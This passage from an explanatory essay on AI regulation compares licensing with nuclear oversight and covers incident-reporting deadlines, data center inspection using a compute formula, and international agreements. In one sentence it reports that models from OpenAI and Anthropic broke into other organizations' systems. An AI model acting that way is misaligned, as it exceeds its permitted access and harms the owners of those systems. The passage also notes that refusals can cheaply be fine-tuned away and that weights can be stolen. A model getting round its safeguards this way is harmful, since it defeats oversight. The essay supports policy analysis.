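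But a good organization can still build a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety teams when their models broke into other organizations' systems. The regulator would also need to approve the riskiest training runs and releases individually.

The regulator might also hesitate to revoke a company's only license if millions of people and businesses relied on its models. It should therefore have smaller penalties available, such as suspending new training runs while existing services continue. Developer licenses could also protect established companies from competition, so the requirements should depend on the danger of the work rather than the company's size.

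### Monitoring after release

Reactor inspectors found problems that reviewers had missed, and an AI regulator could similarly monitor a hosted model. Developers could report successful attempts to bypass safeguards, unusual actions by agents, and near misses. They could also repeat important tests as users found new uses for the model.

The code by Samwald and colleagues sets deadlines for a developer that signs it to first report a serious incident. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, and ten days for a death. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must also normally update its report on its most capable models every six months, unless the models' abilities haven't changed.

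These reports would help a regulator spot patterns across companies, but five days is a long time if copying the weights takes 13 minutes. Monitoring also gives developers a reason to read users' conversations, which may contain medical records or business secrets. Nobody can monitor a copy that someone runs privately on an offline computer.

### The parts that are still physical

Supporters of licensing can reply that the largest training runs do have a location, and that inspectors could find it. These runs need many chips, buildings to house them, and a large supply of electricity. If each of the hypothetical developer's 200,000 chips used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would need 300 megawatts, not much less than the Kemmerer reactor will produce.

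They could also check roughly how much training it could have done. The Commission's guidelines give a formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's maximum speed, and U is the share of that speed it achieves. With 200,000 chips running for 12 million seconds (about 139 days) at half their maximum speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, C is 2.4 × 10^27. If the developer claimed to have used only 10^25 operations, that would imply the chips ran at about 0.2% of their maximum speed, and an inspector would have good reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

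A data center license could require the operator to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips, report big training runs, keep records of how the chips were used, and admit inspectors. The regulator could then stop a training run before it produced a dangerous model that someone could steal.

Supporters of this approach still have to deal with four problems:

- Counting chips doesn't show whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need reliable records of the work.
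- A developer might divide a run among several smaller sites. The EU code asks developers to tell regulators about techniques that make this easier.
- Training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved every year, the hypothetical run would need only a sixteenth as much after four years. About 12,500 of the same chips could then do it in the same time, using 19 megawatts.
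- Altering a finished model can take very little computing power. A hundred of those chips could remove the hypothetical model's refusals in about 28 hours.

Inspecting data centers is therefore a good way to regulate the first developers to reach a new level of ability. It becomes less useful as the computation needed to reach that level falls, and it does little about models that people have already downloaded.

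### Why one country's license isn't enough

A country can refuse to license a reactor within its borders, but it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that its own citizens can download. It can, however, use access to its market as leverage. The EU applies its rules to any developer that offers models in the EU, wherever the developer is based. A developer can avoid these rules by clearly excluding the EU, but a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the developer's duties. This gives the EU some influence over commercial products, but little over criminals who download the model.

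An international agreement could set common limits on publishing dangerous weights, require countries to report very large training runs, and let inspectors visit the data centers. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities, where its inspectors can weigh and sample material such as uranium to check that countries aren't diverting it to weapons. AI inspectors could count chips and examine records, but they couldn't prove that nobody had kept a hidden copy of the weights.

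Governments would also worry that inspectors might steal commercial or military secrets, or that a rival might train a model at an undeclared site. An agreement among the few countries able to do the largest training runs would be easier to reach than a worldwide one and would still cover much of the danger from new models. These countries would have to agree on security and publication rules before training finished to keep the models' weights from spreading.
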